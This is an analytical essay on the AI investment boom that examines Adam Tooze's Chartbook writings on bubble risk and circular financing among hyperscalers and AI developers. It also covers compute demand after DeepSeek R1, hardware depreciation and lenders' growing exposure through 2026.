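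His claim about time horizons is harder to accept. A data centre earns its money over years, so it will need a reliable grid, skilled engineers and courts that enforce contracts well after 2028. Tooze's own *AI in the bond market* includes an extract reporting a forecast by Apollo, an investment firm, that by 2030 half of the ten largest borrowers in the US market for safer corporate bonds will be hyperscalers. Companies that must repay debts in the 2030s have good reason to care about conditions then. They may have kept quiet because Trump could punish them, or because they liked tax cuts and light regulation, which Tooze also mentions. His essay has little direct evidence of what executives believed, beyond a casual remark by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars.

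By the end of 2025 Tooze was writing of "the current bubble". *The malign coincidence revisited* (Chartbook 422) discusses research from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The bank's economists tested whether prices were accelerating away from their previous path, and found that American shares and gold were doing so together for the first time in at least 50 years. The test does not show whether future profits will justify such a rise. Tooze attributed the rise to a self-reinforcing surge of confidence, in which rising prices encouraged lending, lending raised prices further, and small investors joined in. He added that the gains went mainly to the richest fifth of American earners. Neither the essay nor the texts of 2026 mention DeepSeek.

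The podcast returned to the subject on 13 February 2026, and an edited excerpt was published as *Is This What an Economic Bubble Looks Like?* (Abadi 2026). AI companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Tooze estimated that this was roughly 2% of a GDP of about $30 trillion, up from half a percent not long before. He agreed that it was right to think of the spending as a fiscal stimulus. In Keynesian economics, investment and government spending both add demand from outside the usual cycle of income and consumption, but private credit and the companies' own cash funded this stimulus.

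The comparison is useful, but growth depends on the increase in investment, which is smaller than its level, and some of the money goes abroad. Taiwan's huge trade surplus, the subject of a podcast episode that May, comes partly from chips. Tooze also said that AI spending was "not quite" at the level of the nineteenth-century railway booms. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Willison (2025) quotes, had estimated that data-centre spending as a share of GDP was around 20% of the railway peak. Spending had grown a good deal since, but probably not the fivefold needed to match that peak.

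### Record shares beside an oil shock

Tooze is more worried in Chartbook 447, of 10 May 2026, than in the other texts. War with Iran had pushed oil to around $100 a barrel, yet American share prices were at records. Tooze (2026), in *The US economy in May 2026*, asks how investors could accept both facts and finds part of the answer in how AI companies finance each other.

Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in AI developers such as Anthropic, which use investors' money to rent computing from their backers' cloud businesses. When a developer raises funds at a higher valuation, its backers record a gain on their stakes, which increases their reported profits and makes the arrangement look sounder. Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted in the essay, counted $53 billion of such "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon in the first quarter, $49 billion of it explicitly from stakes in private companies. OpenAI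 and Anthropic also made up about half of the cloud order books of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

Tooze then considers a second explanation from the economist Gita Gopinath. Governments have rescued companies and households generously in every crisis since 2020, so investors may expect the state to limit their losses again, even if they don't believe that all is well. Each rescue encourages more risk-taking, and public debt leaves governments less room for the next one.

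Tooze's view of the boom's financing had changed since September. In Chartbook 410, he wrote that the hyperscalers had "plenty of internal financial resources" and that more money would flow in if they needed it. Eight months later, he described their balance sheets as newly stressed and propped up by inflated valuations. He now saw the danger in the boom's own financing, rather than in an outside shock such as a new DeepSeek. This was partly a change of emphasis, since an extract in his *Hyper-scaling* had already reported that the companies' costs were outgrowing their cash flow.

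A defender of the boom could object that circular finance accounts for only part of it. In the same Goldman figures, the five largest hyperscalers had a quarterly income of $155 billion. Without the $53 billion, they still made about $102 billion, mostly by selling advertising, software and computing to outside customers. The $53 billion was also a gain on paper, so the companies could not use it to pay builders. To prove that the boom is mainly circular, Tooze would need to show that outside customers don't want the computing, but he doesn't examine in any of his texts how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. His evidence about order books is stronger than his evidence about profits, because if OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay, a large part of the expected demand would disappear at once.

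The oil shock and record share prices may also be less contradictory than Tooze suggests. Roubini points out in *Oil shocks are no longer so shocking* that political oil shocks since 1990 have hurt economies and markets much less than those of the 1970s did. Record share prices during a war could therefore partly reflect a reasonable judgement about oil, whether or not investors are right about AI.

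### Demand for computing after R1

The overbuilding reading failed as a forecast that cheap models would cut orders for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the three months to January 2025 to $57.0 billion in the three months to October. Its market value, roughly $2.9 trillion after the sell-off, had passed $5 trillion by May 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Fortune reported in October that they planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more.

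AI prices collapsed after the release of R1, as some investors had expected. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in the month of R1's release to four hundredths of a cent.

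If spending on answers had grown by 80% in a year while the price of a given quality fell 13-fold, customers would have been buying about 23 times as much. This rough figure only illustrates the rebound, because in practice many customers moved to better models, and capital spending also pays for training and future capacity. But it suggests an elasticity above 1, as Nadella and Lee expected.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described a similar combination in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which the company published on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that improved algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That ceiling is only about 30 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ or so that V3 took, by the usual rule of six operations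 per active parameter per token. Yet Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. DeepSeek's lesson that better methods can replace chips in a training run has held up well, but companies used the chips they saved to run more experiments and serve more users.

### Whether the investment will pay

None of this proves that the buyers of the chips will make money. Nvidia is paid when it sells a chip, even if the chip later sits idle, and rising construction is consistent with the view that companies are building too much. Telecom companies spent over $100 billion on fibre-optic cable around the end of the 1990s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). The internet grew enormously, but many investors lost their money. Hoffman (2025), in *The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past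 frenzies*, makes the same point about railways, which were useful but "ended in tears for those writing the checks".

AI equipment also has less time to earn back its cost. Kedrosky objects to the railway comparison because data centres are short-lived and need frequent new hardware. If half of the $740 billion goes on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last twenty, the owners need about $92 billion a year, after running costs, to recover what they spent in 2026. If the chips last only three years, they need about $142 billion a year. Better algorithms let old chips produce more answers, but competitors have those algorithms too and can pass the savings on to customers.

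The economist Servaas Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that adding more data, chips and money cannot produce general intelligence, and that the data-centre bubble will therefore pop. Models improved so much during 2026 that his technical claim looks weak. His prediction about the bubble could still be right, because a very capable model can be a poor investment if rivals sell something similar for a tenth of the price.

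Lenders increasingly share that risk. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, calculates that AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds and 87% of venture capital funding, according to DSHR (2026). In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which is close to Tooze's complaint in May. In December 2025 Tooze had been somewhat reassured that professional investors were cautious, since small shareholders may have borrowed less than hedge funds and would do less damage in a crash. Debt on this scale makes that less reassuring, because insurers and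 pension funds buy investment-grade bonds to avoid betting on technology.
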